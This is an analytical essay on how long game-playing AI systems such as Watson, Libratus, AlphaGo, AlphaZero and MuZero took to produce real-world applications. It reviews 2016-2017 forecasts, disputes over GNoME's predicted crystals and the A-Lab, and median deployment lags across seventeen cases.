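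Almost 30 years later, researchers were still working on the same problem in simulation. *Traffic pattern-aware elevator dispatching via deep reinforcement learning* (Wan, Lee and Shin, 2024) calls the lift study seminal and lists obstacles to practical use. One later method needed to know how many people were waiting on each floor, which ordinary lifts can't measure. Others needed a separate controller for each traffic pattern and another program to choose between them. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet, 2025) modelled six real lifts at a university in Amsterdam, and its method again beat a traditional set of rules. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) turned a simplified version of the problem, with one lift, into a benchmark for algorithms.

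In the second study, *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Job-shop Scheduling*, Zhang and Dietterich (1995) scheduled the installation and testing of cargo for NASA's space shuttles. Their program started with a schedule that ignored shortages of staff and equipment, then repaired the conflicts one at a time. It chose each repair by looking one step ahead and evaluating the possible schedules with a network trained by TD-Gammon's learning method. After learning on small problems, it did better on larger ones than the best existing method, which used simulated annealing, the technique that later competed with AlphaChip. But the older method was already in regular use at the Kennedy Space Center, while Zhang and Dietterich reported only tests on simulated problems.

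The third assigned radio channels to mobile-phone calls. Two nearby cells of a phone network can't use the same channel at once. Suppose three cells in a row share two channels, and each outer cell has one call. If both calls use the same channel, the middle cell can use the other one, but if they use different channels, a caller in the middle can't connect. In *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Channel Allocation in Cellular Telephone Systems*, Singh and Bertsekas simulated 49 cells with 70 channels. Their program blocked far fewer calls than a fixed division of the channels and somewhat fewer than the best flexible scheme they could find.

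In 1998 Moody and Saffell wrote that reinforcement learning had had "relatively few successful, practical applications". Their notable examples included the lifts and the shuttle, though the published studies had tested both only in simulation. They also listed Neurogammon, which had learned from experts' games, not by reinforcement learning. Even this short, sceptical list made reinforcement learning look more practical than it was.

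### Deep Blue and Watson

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula built on human chess knowledge, so it had little in common with AlphaGo except that both searched through possible future moves. IBM said the same kind of computing could help design drugs, analyse financial risk and find patterns in large databases.

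Computers like Deep Blue did do such work, but that had little to do with chess. Deep Blue was a version of a supercomputer that IBM already sold, with 480 added chips that could only play chess. Counting those other uses as results of the match would credit it with the sales of an existing product.

Watson, IBM's question-answering system, beat the two most famous *Jeopardy!* champions in February 2011. It searched 200 million pages of text for possible answers and picked the one with the strongest support. IBM chose medicine as Watson's main new market. From 2012, the MD Anderson Cancer Center worked with IBM on a version that would read patients' records and recommend treatments.

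*This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer* (Eadicicco, 2017) mentioned in February 2017 that Watson was in use for "everything from diagnosing diseases to aiding in online shopping". That same month the press reported an audit of MD Anderson's Watson project, which had cost $62 million without producing a tool that doctors used to treat patients. The audit covered contracts and spending but didn't assess the technology. The hospital had also switched to a new electronic records system that the tool couldn't read, so poor management was part of the problem.

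But the technology also had problems. IBM sold hospitals a separate product, Watson for Oncology, and a September 2017 investigation cited in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) found that it was struggling too. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had worked with the Watson team, told the magazine that *Jeopardy!* questions need little common sense and that understanding a medical article is much harder. Engineers can also check quiz answers against a key and find out at once whether a change has helped, whereas a cancer treatment may take years to judge, and nobody learns how the patient would have done on a different one.

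In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health data business to an investment firm, Francisco Partners. Much of the business came from companies IBM had bought rather than from the quiz program, so the price would be a poor measure of Watson's value. But IBM had given up on its most prominent plan for Watson within 11 years of the victory.

### From poker to military planning

Poker looks more like business or war than Go does, because some of the cards are hidden. In January 2017 Libratus, built by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It finished more than $1.7 million in chips ahead after 120,000 hands.

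Libratus had three parts. The first worked out a strategy before the match for a simplified version of the game. The second recalculated the strategy late in each hand, every time the opponent acted. The third identified the weaknesses that opponents exploited most and fixed them overnight on a supercomputer. The program's bluffs came from its calculations, and nobody taught it to bluff. Sandholm told Eadicicco that the program would have failed with an older version of any one part.

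Sandholm said the methods would suit negotiations between businesses, military planning, cybersecurity, finance and some kinds of medical treatment, and that companies now had a strong reason to use them. In December 2017, Axios' *AI can beat humans only one game at a time* added political campaigns to the list.

The first application was military planning. Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme* reports that Sandholm founded a company called Strategy Robot in early 2018. That August, about a year and a half after the match, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave it a $10 million contract to study how the algorithms could apply to military simulations. In 2019 Pluribus, which Carnegie Mellon built with Facebook, beat professionals at six-player poker. A contract record, HigherGov's *FA864921C0006*, cites both poker results and lists $2.7 million from the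 US Air Force for December 2020 to August 2022. According to the record, the company had been working on an Air Force planning problem for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff since November 2018.

It is harder to tell whether anyone has relied on the software to make a real plan. *Sandholm Wins AAAI Engelmore Award* (Spice, 2020) says that Strategy Robot "develops and fields" products for defence and intelligence, and that another of Sandholm's companies, Strategic Machine, serves business, finance and gaming. "Fields" implies actual use, but the wording may be promotional because it comes from a university's announcement of a prize for its own professor.

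The Pentagon was still looking for such software in 2026. Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026) summarises a call for proposals that the Pentagon issued that May under a research programme for companies. The Pentagon wanted a program that learns by self-play in detailed simulations, looks for a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own), and beats expert human planners. Bidders needed a mature prototype, so the Pentagon presumably believed at least one existed. But if the armed forces already used such a program widely, they would have had less reason to pay for another under a research scheme.

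Sandholm's best-documented effect on the world comes from his algorithms for matching donors and patients, which the US national kidney exchange has used since 2010, seven years before Libratus. The Alfred Kordelin Foundation's profile of him, *Professor Tuomas Sandholm Develops AI That Saves Lives*, describes this work alongside Strategy Robot. A forecaster who credited both to poker would be counting an application that came before the game result and solved a different problem.

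### Dota 2, StarCraft II and Diplomacy

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. It had trained by playing the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself each day. It won 99.4% of its games against the public, although VentureBeat reports that within days some ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

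OpenAI had already used the same training system on a robot hand. In July 2018, nine months before the championship match, the hand could turn a block to show a chosen side. In October 2019 it solved a Rubik's Cube. Conventional software calculated the turns, and the network moved the fingers. When the cube was fully scrambled, the hand succeeded in only about 20% of attempts. OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team by 2021, and the hand never became a product.

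The learning algorithm found much wider use than the Dota program. OpenAI had published it in 2017 as proximal policy optimisation. It limits how much each round of training can change a network's behaviour, which makes learning more stable. It was also used to train InstructGPT and the racing drone Swift. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, told VentureBeat that systems like OpenAI Five hadn't created value outside their game. That was fair to the Dota program but too harsh on the algorithm, which became one of the most widely used in AI. The Dota project tested the algorithm at a very large scale but didn't produce it, so the match is a poor starting point for measuring how fast it spread.

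In January 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals at StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only part of the map. By October it ranked above 99.8% of active players. It learned first from human games and then by playing against a group of programs, some of which were trained to expose its weaknesses. DeepMind said its methods for making predictions over long sequences might help with weather forecasting, climate modelling and language.

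In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and often break their promises. Robbins describes in *The Games AIs Play* how Cicero combined planning and reinforcement learning with a language model that wrote its messages. In an online league, it finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Meta suggested that similar programs could teach people new skills through long conversations or play characters in video games.

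Chatbots now do the first of these without needing Cicero's planning method. DeepMind has since built successful weather models, trained by supervised learning on past weather. So both predictions partly came true by other means, as with protein folding. Neither AlphaStar nor Cicero has led to a well-known product, though parts of either may be used in other systems.

### What happens when these cases are left out

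Of the eight programs described here, Watson and the two poker programs led to products that somebody paid for, though IBM later abandoned Watson's main use. The other five have no clear case of a game-playing system going into regular use outside games. AlphaGo's best-known successors have a stronger record. They include AlphaFold, MuZero on YouTube and AlphaChip, all of which reached real users within about six years. An estimate based only on those three would wrongly suggest that a game victory nearly always leads to something useful.

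This is selection bias, in which the choice of cases changes the answer, and it affects estimates of speed as well as frequency. For example, if three of ten hypothetical game results reach practical use after two, four and six years, and the other seven still haven't after ten, the average delay among the successes is four years. The median delay across all ten is more than ten years, and some may never reach practical use. Counting only the successes therefore makes the technology look faster than it is.

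Publicity makes the bias worse. Companies announce the applications that work and seldom mention the ones they drop. DeepMind's failed attempt to fold proteins by reinforcement learning is public mostly because journalists later wanted to know how AlphaFold had succeeded. Successful systems also get linked to a famous game afterwards. AlphaChip, for example, got its name four years after the first paper. The eight programs here are also a selected sample, since they all won games the public cared about.

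Some uses may also have gone unreported. A trading firm that profits from a poker algorithm has good reason to keep quiet, and so does an army. A lift manufacturer may have put a learned controller into its products without writing a paper. Strategy Robot's work for the Joint Chiefs is publicly known largely because the company described it in an application for more money. VentureBeat also lists choosing which videos and advertisements to show people online as a use of reinforcement learning, and companies publish few details of how those systems work.

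The absence of reported uses is stronger evidence of failure in some fields than in others. If Watson had transformed cancer treatment, doctors would probably have noticed, and IBM would have advertised it. Silence from a hedge fund is almost no evidence. The practical use of AlphaStar and Cicero is better classified as "unknown" than "no use", while Watson's work at MD Anderson can be classified as a failure.

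## How well did the predictions made in 2016 and 2017 hold up?

The morning after AlphaGo's first win over Lee Sedol, Hassabis told The Verge, a technology news site, what he expected from AI in phone assistants, medicine, household robots and scientific research (Byford, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*). When DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, he made bolder claims about science, and several researchers explained why they doubted them. Enough time has passed to check what happened, when, and whether it came about as people expected.

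### Phone assistants

In 2016 assistants such as Siri followed scripts, and Hassabis said they became "pretty useless" as soon as a user strayed from them. He thought they would have to learn instead. He expected subtle improvements "in the next two to three years" and "a big step change" in "four to five, five-plus years".

The subtle improvements came earlier than predicted. In October 2017, 19 months after the interview, Google Assistant began speaking with voices generated by WaveNet, a DeepMind network trained on recordings of people talking. The big change took longer than predicted, unless "five-plus" has no upper limit. ChatGPT appeared six years and eight months after the interview, and Google began letting Android users replace its older assistant with Gemini in February 2024, after almost eight years.

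Hassabis was right that learning would replace scripts in assistants. When Byford asked how AlphaGo's training could apply to something as varied as a phone, Hassabis said there was "tons of data" to learn from, and language models did come to work roughly that way. But he then described a plan to train AlphaGo "literally starting from nothing", and assistants didn't develop that way.

That plan was also a fairly good forecast. He thought AlphaGo could learn without human games, that training might take a few months, and that the result would be no stronger. AlphaGo Zero did learn without human games, but it took only three days to become much stronger than the version that beat Lee.

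The day before the match, Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, asked in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced an assistant that was highly competent with language. He said this was hard to answer. He was more confident about the match. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's strength with different numbers of processors, and Brundage extended that trend to the longer thinking time allowed in Seoul. This put AlphaGo at roughly Lee's level, so he gave it "a very good chance" of winning.

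Brundage also questioned the common claim that experts had thought such a win was ten years away. He knew of no rigorous survey, and one expert on game-playing AI had told him a year earlier that it would take five years at most. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go programs' ratings and predicted superhuman play within four years, about a year too early. Phone assistants had no comparable ratings to extrapolate from.

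### Medicine, robots and research assistants

A few weeks before the match, DeepMind had announced a partnership with Britain's National Health Service. The partnership's first product was Streams, an app for doctors and nurses that warned of kidney injuries using a standard formula. Hassabis said more sophisticated machine learning could come later, but as far as is publicly known, it was never added. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free, the London hospital trust testing the app, had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. Google later took over DeepMind's health team, and in 2021 it confirmed that it was shutting Streams down.

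Hassabis also expected AI to diagnose illness from medical images, and this happened quickly. In April 2018 the US regulator authorised a program from IDx that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. That August, DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London reported that an experimental network could match specialists at deciding from eye scans which patients needed urgent treatment. Both programs used supervised learning. Hassabis had mentioned using reinforcement learning in health, but he may have meant only for tracking people's vital signs and habits over time.

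He said that robots for cleaning homes or looking after elderly people would be extremely useful, but this was closer to a wish than a forecast, since he gave no date and added that he didn't think much about robotics.

In 2016, Hassabis was most excited about AI research assistants, which would do "a lot of the drudgery work", find relevant articles and spot patterns in huge datasets. DeepMind's Co-Scientist now goes further. Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026) reports that Co-Scientist used to generate only hypotheses but now plans experiments, operates laboratory equipment and writes papers. DeepMind says it has tested this approach in three fields, including the synthesis of new materials. Hassabis gave no date for research assistants, and he did not mention language models, which Co-Scientist relies on because it is built on Gemini.

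### The promises for AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's own prediction, in its October 2017 announcement, was so cautious that almost nothing could prove it wrong. Silver and Hassabis wrote that if similar techniques could be applied to protein folding, energy use or new materials, the results had "the potential to positively impact society".

DeepMind made bolder claims to reporters. Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* reports the company's claim that the algorithm would suit a wide variety of problems with minor modifications. Hassabis talked about finding a room-temperature superconductor. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but the known ones work only when very cold or under enormous pressure. Tim Salimans, a researcher at OpenAI, told the same reporter that the method was "certainly not general enough to directly apply to these other problems",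 though it might be a first step.

According to Quartz's *DeepMind wants to find the next miracle material*, Hassabis set out two conditions for using AlphaGo Zero on a new problem. The system needed a realistic simulator and an objective, meaning a number to raise or lower, such as a new material's conductivity.

The materials scientists who spoke to Quartz thought the simulator was the problem. Evan Reed of Stanford said an ordinary sample contains around 10²³ atoms, which can be arranged in countless ways that give it different properties. He called calculating those properties often enough for a program to learn from them "a completely intractable problem". And no physics program could predict how cold a high-temperature superconductor had to be to work. Valentin Stanev of the University of Maryland thought a solution would need quantum computers.

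Gerbrand Ceder of Berkeley said that existing algorithms did much of what DeepMind was proposing, but that experimental data was scarce. The equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's practice games would be a machine that made compounds, measured them and used the results to choose what to make next.

Four months later Quanta Magazine surveyed wider doubts. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wasn't sure that AlphaZero's ideas would "generalize readily", because games are so unusual. Three differences came up repeatedly:

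- **Hidden information.** Go players see the whole board, but a doctor or negotiator doesn't see everything that matters. This turned out to be less of a barrier in games than it seemed. The article described StarCraft II as beyond AI's reach, and AlphaStar beat two professionals at it 11 months later.
- **Unclear goals.** A self-driving car has to balance speed, law and safety, and nobody can write that down as simply as winning a game. Training programs on people's preferences, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017, turned out to be a partial answer.
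- **Imperfect simulators.** Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, pointed out that all the famous results came from worlds a computer could simulate perfectly. This objection held up best. DeepMind's later successes with the full method were mostly in video encoding, computer code and formal proofs, where software can carry out each step exactly.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, was more optimistic. He told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning and self-play might help train dialogue systems. He was right about reinforcement learning, but the role of self-play is still unknown.

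### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

DeepMind's main result in materials came in November 2023, six years after it announced AlphaGo Zero. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a system that looks for stable crystals. A crystal is a solid whose atoms form a repeating pattern, and it is stable if its atoms can't lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds.

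Suppose two elements, X and Y, form one known compound, XY, whose energy is 1.0 units per atom below that of the separate elements. A candidate with the formula X₃Y is compared with a mixture of XY and leftover X. Half the atoms in that mixture belong to XY, so its energy is 0.5 units per atom below that of the elements. The candidate counts as stable if its energy is 0.6 below, but at 0.4 below it would tend to break down into the mixture. Researchers call the boundary set by the lowest-energy known compounds and mixtures the convex hull.

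Physicists can calculate a crystal's energy approximately with density functional theory, a standard simplification of quantum mechanics, but this is too slow for billions of candidates. GNoME therefore works in rounds:

1. It generates candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. This produced more than a billion over the whole project.
2. A graph neural network, the kind AlphaChip uses for circuits, estimates each candidate's energy and discards the unpromising ones.
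3. The slow calculation checks the rest.
4. The network trains on the results, and the next round begins.

After six rounds, more than 80% of the candidates the network picked passed the check, up from less than 6% at the start. A second version, which started from chemical formulas alone, improved from under 3% to 33%. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known ones. Many of these were not stable compared with the other new structures, which left 381,000 on the new convex hull. About 48,000 stable crystals had been known before.

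GNoME and AlphaGo Zero both use a network to choose where to run a compute-intensive calculation, then train the network on the result. But GNoME doesn't look ahead through sequences of moves or use reinforcement learning, so it is at most an example of organisational transfer.

GNoME also avoided part of Reed's objection because it solved an easier problem. The calculation it uses shows only whether a perfectly ordered crystal would be stable at absolute zero, not whether anyone can make the crystal or what it would be good for.

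### Were they new, and were they materials?

Merchant and colleagues described their result as a nearly tenfold increase in the stable materials known to humanity. Cheetham and Seshadri, two chemists with long experience of making new compounds, disagreed. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), they reported finding "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

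Their most serious objection concerns disorder. Terbium and samarium, for example, are so alike that in a real crystal they would almost certainly be mixed at random across the same positions. GNoME lists a compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen in which each metal has its own positions. If the metals were mixed, the compound would have the same structure as one known since 1960. The calculation favours the ordered version because it leaves out heat, which promotes mixing.

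This kind of error shows up in the statistics, because putting similar atoms in separate places makes a crystal less symmetrical. The two most common types of symmetry in the main database of known crystals account for about 16% of its entries, but only about 2% of GNoME's.

Cheetham and Seshadri also counted more than 18,000 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in tiny quantities. Another 23,500 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list.

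The two chemists picked ten entries at random and matched all ten to known structures. Ten is a small sample, and the result would not be very surprising even if a quarter of the full list had new structures. They accept that a familiar structure with new elements can also be a real discovery. But if the elements would really be mixed at random, even the claim to a new compound is doubtful. They thought GNoME's general approach was sound and expected the list to contain some real novelties, though they hadn't found a striking one. They also objected to the word "materials", which chemists usually reserve for compounds with a demonstrated use.

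Later work mostly supports them on disorder. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports that many GNoME structures appear to be ordered versions of known disordered crystals, and cites predictions that most of the list is prone to disorder. Its automatic comparison found a known disordered relative for only 0.73% of the GNoME structures tested, but the paper attributes this to gaps in the experimental records. *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* estimates that 39 to 47% of the structures in the Materials Project, a public database that GNoME learned from, are probably disordered too. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) describes a similar dispute over MatterGen, Microsoft's crystal generator, whose test compound may belong to a known disordered family.

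The best evidence for GNoME is that 736 of its structures matched crystals that other researchers had made without its help. These matches show that the method can find real compounds, but not that it sped anything up.

### The robot laboratory

On the day the GNoME paper came out, Ceder's group published a paper on the machine he had asked for in 2017. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, in which robots make inorganic powders and software plans the experiments and interprets the results. The team chose 58 target compounds using data from the Materials Project and DeepMind, and reported that the A-Lab made 41 of them in 17 days.

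Other scientists questioned whether the laboratory had identified its products correctly and whether they were new. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues withdrew one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also rechecked the other 40 by hand and confirmed 36, but the evidence for four was inconclusive. They explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* found that two of the products were already in the database of known crystals with the same composition.

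The A-Lab made most of what it set out to make, which is impressive for 17 days of automated work, but the result is much weaker as evidence of discovery.

### Materials in 2026

Making the predicted crystals is still a bottleneck. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) calls existing methods for predicting whether a crystal can be made unreliable. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues reported some progress in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025). They scored candidates from GNoME and two other databases on how easy they would be to make, then tried to make 16 and succeeded with seven in three days. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) identified 17 GNoME structures that researchers had recently made, but GNoME may not have given them the idea.

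DeepMind also decided it needed a laboratory. Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*, announced plans for one in Britain in 2026, where robots would make and test hundreds of materials a day. They again mentioned superconductors that work at everyday temperatures and pressures. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that automated laboratories already run around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer treatment, though the article questions whether their results can be trusted.

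AI has found superconductors, but they work only at very low temperatures. *Can Alibaba’s AI transform superconducting materials discovery?* (Chang, July 2026) describes Elements Claw, an AI agent from the Chinese company Alibaba's research academy and two universities. Zhao (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, reports that the agent screened 2.4 million crystals and picked out 68,000 possible superconductors, and that the team has made four of them and confirmed that they superconduct. The best one superconducts only below 6.5 kelvins, or about −267°C.

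A network learned to predict the critical temperature from data, with an average error of less than one degree, so the team didn't need the physics program that Reed had said was missing. That is good enough to find more superconductors like the known ones. It is much less clear that it would help find one that works at room temperature, since there are no confirmed examples to learn from.

### Problems, dates and methods

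| Forecast | Did it happen? | When? | By AlphaGo's method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle gains in phone assistants in 2–3 years | Yes | After 19 months | No |
| Big change in phone assistants in 4–5 years or more | Yes | After nearly 7–8 years | No |
| Diagnosis from medical images (no date) | Yes | After about 2 years | No |
| AI research assistants (no date) | Yes | By 2026 | Mostly no, as far as is known |
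| Protein folding (no date) | Yes | 3 years after the 2017 announcement | No |
| Lower energy use (no date) | Yes, in cooling | Before the 2017 announcement | No |
| New materials (no date) | Partly | 6 years after the 2017 announcement | No |
| Room-temperature superconductor (no date) | No | – | – |

The forecasts about which problems AI would solve held up best, but they are less impressive than they look in the table because DeepMind was partly announcing its own plans. It had a team working on proteins a year before it named protein folding as a target, and it had already announced its savings on cooling. An outside forecaster would have lacked both DeepMind's inside knowledge and its means of making the predictions come true.

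Few of the forecasts had dates. Hassabis was too cautious about small changes to phone assistants and too optimistic about large ones, but two forecasts about one product are too few to show a pattern. Brundage's and Yamashita's forecasts about Go were nearly right because they could extend a measured trend.

DeepMind's forecasts about methods held up worst. AlphaGo Zero's algorithm didn't solve any of the three problems in the 2017 announcement. Hassabis's broader claim that systems that learn would beat systems that follow scripts held up much better, but it would have fitted nearly every successful AI system of the following decade.

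The sceptics judged AlphaGo Zero's method more accurately than they judged the scientific problems. Reed and Ceder correctly saw that it had no adequate simulator for materials science. But the lack of a simulator ruled out only that method. Protein folding lacked one too, yet it was the first of the big scientific targets to be solved. Hassabis now accepts plenty of data as a substitute for a simulator, but the search for a room-temperature superconductor still has neither.

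## How long were the lags, and what explains the differences?

The typical wait from the Go match in Seoul to a first result on a real problem was about six years. For production use, it was six years, eight and a half, or more than ten, depending on how one counts the projects that haven't yet reached production, which are nearly half of those on record.

### Seventeen cases

A "first result" is the earliest public evidence that a system worked on the real problem, even in a test. "Production use" means people relied on it for ordinary work. The second column names the game program the builders started from, or AlphaGo if they named none. Some of the systems assigned to AlphaGo by default are only very loosely linked to it, since the balloons and chatbots draw more on work with Atari games. The numbers in brackets are months since March 2016.

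| Case | Game result | First real-world result | Production use | Wide use | Fidelity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical synthesis planning | AlphaGo | Feb 2017 (11) | About 2021 (60) | Date unclear | Search only | Routes for 92% of test molecules in a minute |
| AlphaFold | AlphaGo | Dec 2018 (33) | Jul 2021 (64) | Jul 2022 (76) | Organisational | Near-experimental accuracy |
| Balloons | AlphaGo | Jul 2019 (40) | By Dec 2020 (57) | Never, Loon closed | Partial | More time near target, less power |
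| AlphaChip | AlphaGo | Apr 2020 (49) | Aug 2020 (53) | None known | Partial | Disputed |
| U-2 radar | MuZero | Dec 2020 (57) | None known | – | Full | Not published |
| YouTube compression | MuZero | Dec 2020 (57) | By Feb 2022 (71) | Some or most of YouTube | Full | 4% fewer bits |
| Sorting code | AlphaZero | Jan 2022 (70) | Apr 2022 (73) | By Jun 2023 (87) | Full | 1.7% on long lists, up to 70% on short |
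| Tokamak control | AlphaGo | Feb 2022 (71) | None known | – | Partial | Less design work |
| Chatbots trained on preferences | AlphaGo | Mar 2022 (72) | Nov 2022 (80) | Date unclear | Partial | Preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time |
| Racing drones | AlphaGo | Jun 2022 (75) | None known | – | Partial | Won 15 of 25 races |
| Matrix multiplication | AlphaZero | Oct 2022 (79) | None known | – | Full | 76 multiplications instead of 80 for one size |
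| Chip memory | MuZero | 2023 (82–93) | None known | – | Full | 0.59% faster |
| Data-centre scheduling | AlphaZero | Jun 2023 (87) | None known | – | Full | Up to 19% less underused hardware |
| GNoME's crystals | AlphaGo | Nov 2023 (92) | None known | – | Organisational | 381,000 candidates, few made |
| AlphaEvolve | AlphaGo | About May 2024 (98) | About May 2024 (98) | None known | Organisational | 0.7% of Google's computing |
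| AlphaProof | AlphaZero | Jul 2024 (100) | None known | – | Full | Three of six Olympiad problems |
| Reasoning models (o1) | AlphaGo | Sep 2024 (102) | Sep 2024 (102) | Date unclear | Partial | 74% on a contest, up from 9% |

The table leaves out Google's data-centre cooling, which began two years before the match. It also leaves out Tesla's parking planner and Gemini's Deep Think, because too little information about them is public to grade them. The synthesis planner has its own label because it kept the search but not the reinforcement learning.

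Some of these dates are firmer than others. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) announced the second contest result on 30 November 2020, 56 months after the match, but the table uses the first contest win, in 2018. The date for AlphaFold's wide use is when DeepMind released predictions for nearly all known proteins. That release made the predictions available to biologists, but it doesn't show how many used them. DeepMind announced the YouTube system on 11 February 2022, 27 months after MuZero, but the system was already running by then, so the true lag is somewhat shorter.

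Only the sorting code has a public record that wasn't written entirely by its developer. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) announced the code on 7 June 2023, 14 months after it was added to the C++ library on 8 April 2022 (Klauser, 2022). Dating production use by the announcement would give a lag of 87 months instead of 73. Other companies' announcements may come just as late.

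The U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot* dates the U-2 flight to 15 December 2020, after more than half a million simulated training runs. The full-transfer grade is based on an Air Force message, quoted by The Washington Times (2020), that "we modified world-leading μZero gaming algorithms" to run the radar. Without a technical paper, outsiders can't check how much of MuZero remained in the modified system.

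### Cases that are still waiting

The median lag to a first result is 72 months. The median lag to production is 71 months for the nine cases that reached it. The second median is lower because it excludes the eight cases with no known production use, most of which had late first results.

An invented example shows how to put such cases back. Suppose that six projects try to use a new method:

| Project | Months so far | In production? |
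|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Yes |
| B | 30 | Yes |
| C | 40 | Yes |
| D | 72 | Still waiting in December 2026 |
| E | 72 | Still waiting in December 2026 |
| F | 24 | Still waiting in December 2026 |

The median lag of the three finished projects is 30 months. D and E are unfinished, but both of their lags will exceed 72 months, longer than any of the other three, so the median of the first five projects is 40 months.

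F started recently, and its 24 months don't show whether it will turn out faster or slower than B. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts F among the waiting projects for as long as anyone has watched it and then drops it from the count. One of six projects finishes at 20 months, one of the remaining four at 30 months, and one of three at 40 months, so the estimated share still waiting after 40 months is

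5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.42

At 30 months the share was still 0.63. It first falls below half at 40 months, so the median is again 40.

The real cases are easier to analyze if we measure every lag from the Go match, because every unfinished case has then lasted 129 months, longer than any finished one took. The next table also shows the lags measured from each case's own game program (December 2017 for AlphaZero and November 2019 for MuZero).

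| Cases | Start | Median to first result | Median to production, finished cases | Median to production, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | Go match | 72 | 71 | 102 |
| All 17 | Own program | 58 | 60 | 85 to 102 |
| 7 full transfers | Go match | 79 | 72 | More than 129 |
| 7 full transfers | Own program | 49 | 40 | More than 85 |

The medians for finished full transfers rest on only two cases, YouTube and the sorting code. The other five have no known production use, so they give forecasters only a lower limit on how long the complete method takes to reach production. The 79 months from AlphaZero to AlphaProof, for example, end at a contest result rather than production use.

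Measuring from the start of each case's own program makes full transfers look much quicker, cutting their median time to a first result from 79 months to 49. Counting the 2020 contest instead of the 2018 one as AlphaFold's first result leaves the overall median at 72 months.

Even the 102 months is probably too low, because most failed ideas are missing from the table. The room-temperature superconductor that Hassabis hoped for is one example. Silver told the BBC in 2020 that MuZero might help with virtual assistants, personalised medicine, and search and rescue, but the method has no publicly known results in any of these areas. Adding two of them to the 17 would raise the median time to production above 129 months. However, a company may be using one of the "none known" systems without saying so, which would lower the median.

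The cases that reached production did so a median of eight months after their first result. Most of the lag came before that result, when no one had publicly shown that the method worked on the problem. Secrecy exaggerates this pattern a little, because o1 and AlphaEvolve were already in use when outsiders first heard of them.

### Simulators and automatic checks

In 2017, Hassabis named two conditions for applying AlphaGo Zero to other problems: a realistic simulator and an objective to maximize or minimize. These conditions don't explain how quickly results arrived, because the two earliest came from systems without good simulators. The synthesis planner couldn't test a new reaction, and AlphaFold couldn't reliably check a new protein shape.

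AlphaProof fits the simulator explanation worst. Lean gave it a perfect simulator, yet its first result came later than that of any other full transfer. It had to wait for a language model good enough to suggest the steps. So did AlphaEvolve and o1, and these three have the latest first results in the table. Waiting for another technology to mature explains the slowest cases better than the lack of a simulator does.

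Having a simulator helps explain how much of the original game-playing method each case kept. In every full transfer whose training is documented, software could either carry out each action or supply the experience from which the program learned to predict the action's effects. None of the cases that had to rely on experimental data or people's judgements kept the whole method.

Having an objective that a program can check greatly shortened the lag in some cases. AlphaDev tested its code after every instruction it added, and for lists of three items it could try every possible order, which left little doubt that the result was correct. But AlphaTensor's methods are just as easy to verify, and they have no known production use 50 months after publication.

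ChatGPT fits this explanation worst. It was trained on people's preferences, yet it reached the public 22 months before o1, which was trained on answers that could be checked. Automatic scores can also be misleading, as they were with AlphaChip and chip memory.

### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

In the YouTube, Loon and TPU projects, Alphabet's researchers had customers inside the company and a financial reason to look for them. Kahn reports that other Alphabet companies paid DeepMind more than $1.1 billion in 2020, over $760 million more than the year before.

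Control over deployment does seem to shorten the last stage. AlphaChip went from preprint to a production chip in four months, while the chatbots took eight months, YouTube took 14 and the balloons took at most 17. AlphaFold, which had to persuade outside biologists, took 31 months from its first contest to its public release, but only eight months from its second contest. Synthesis planning took about four years.

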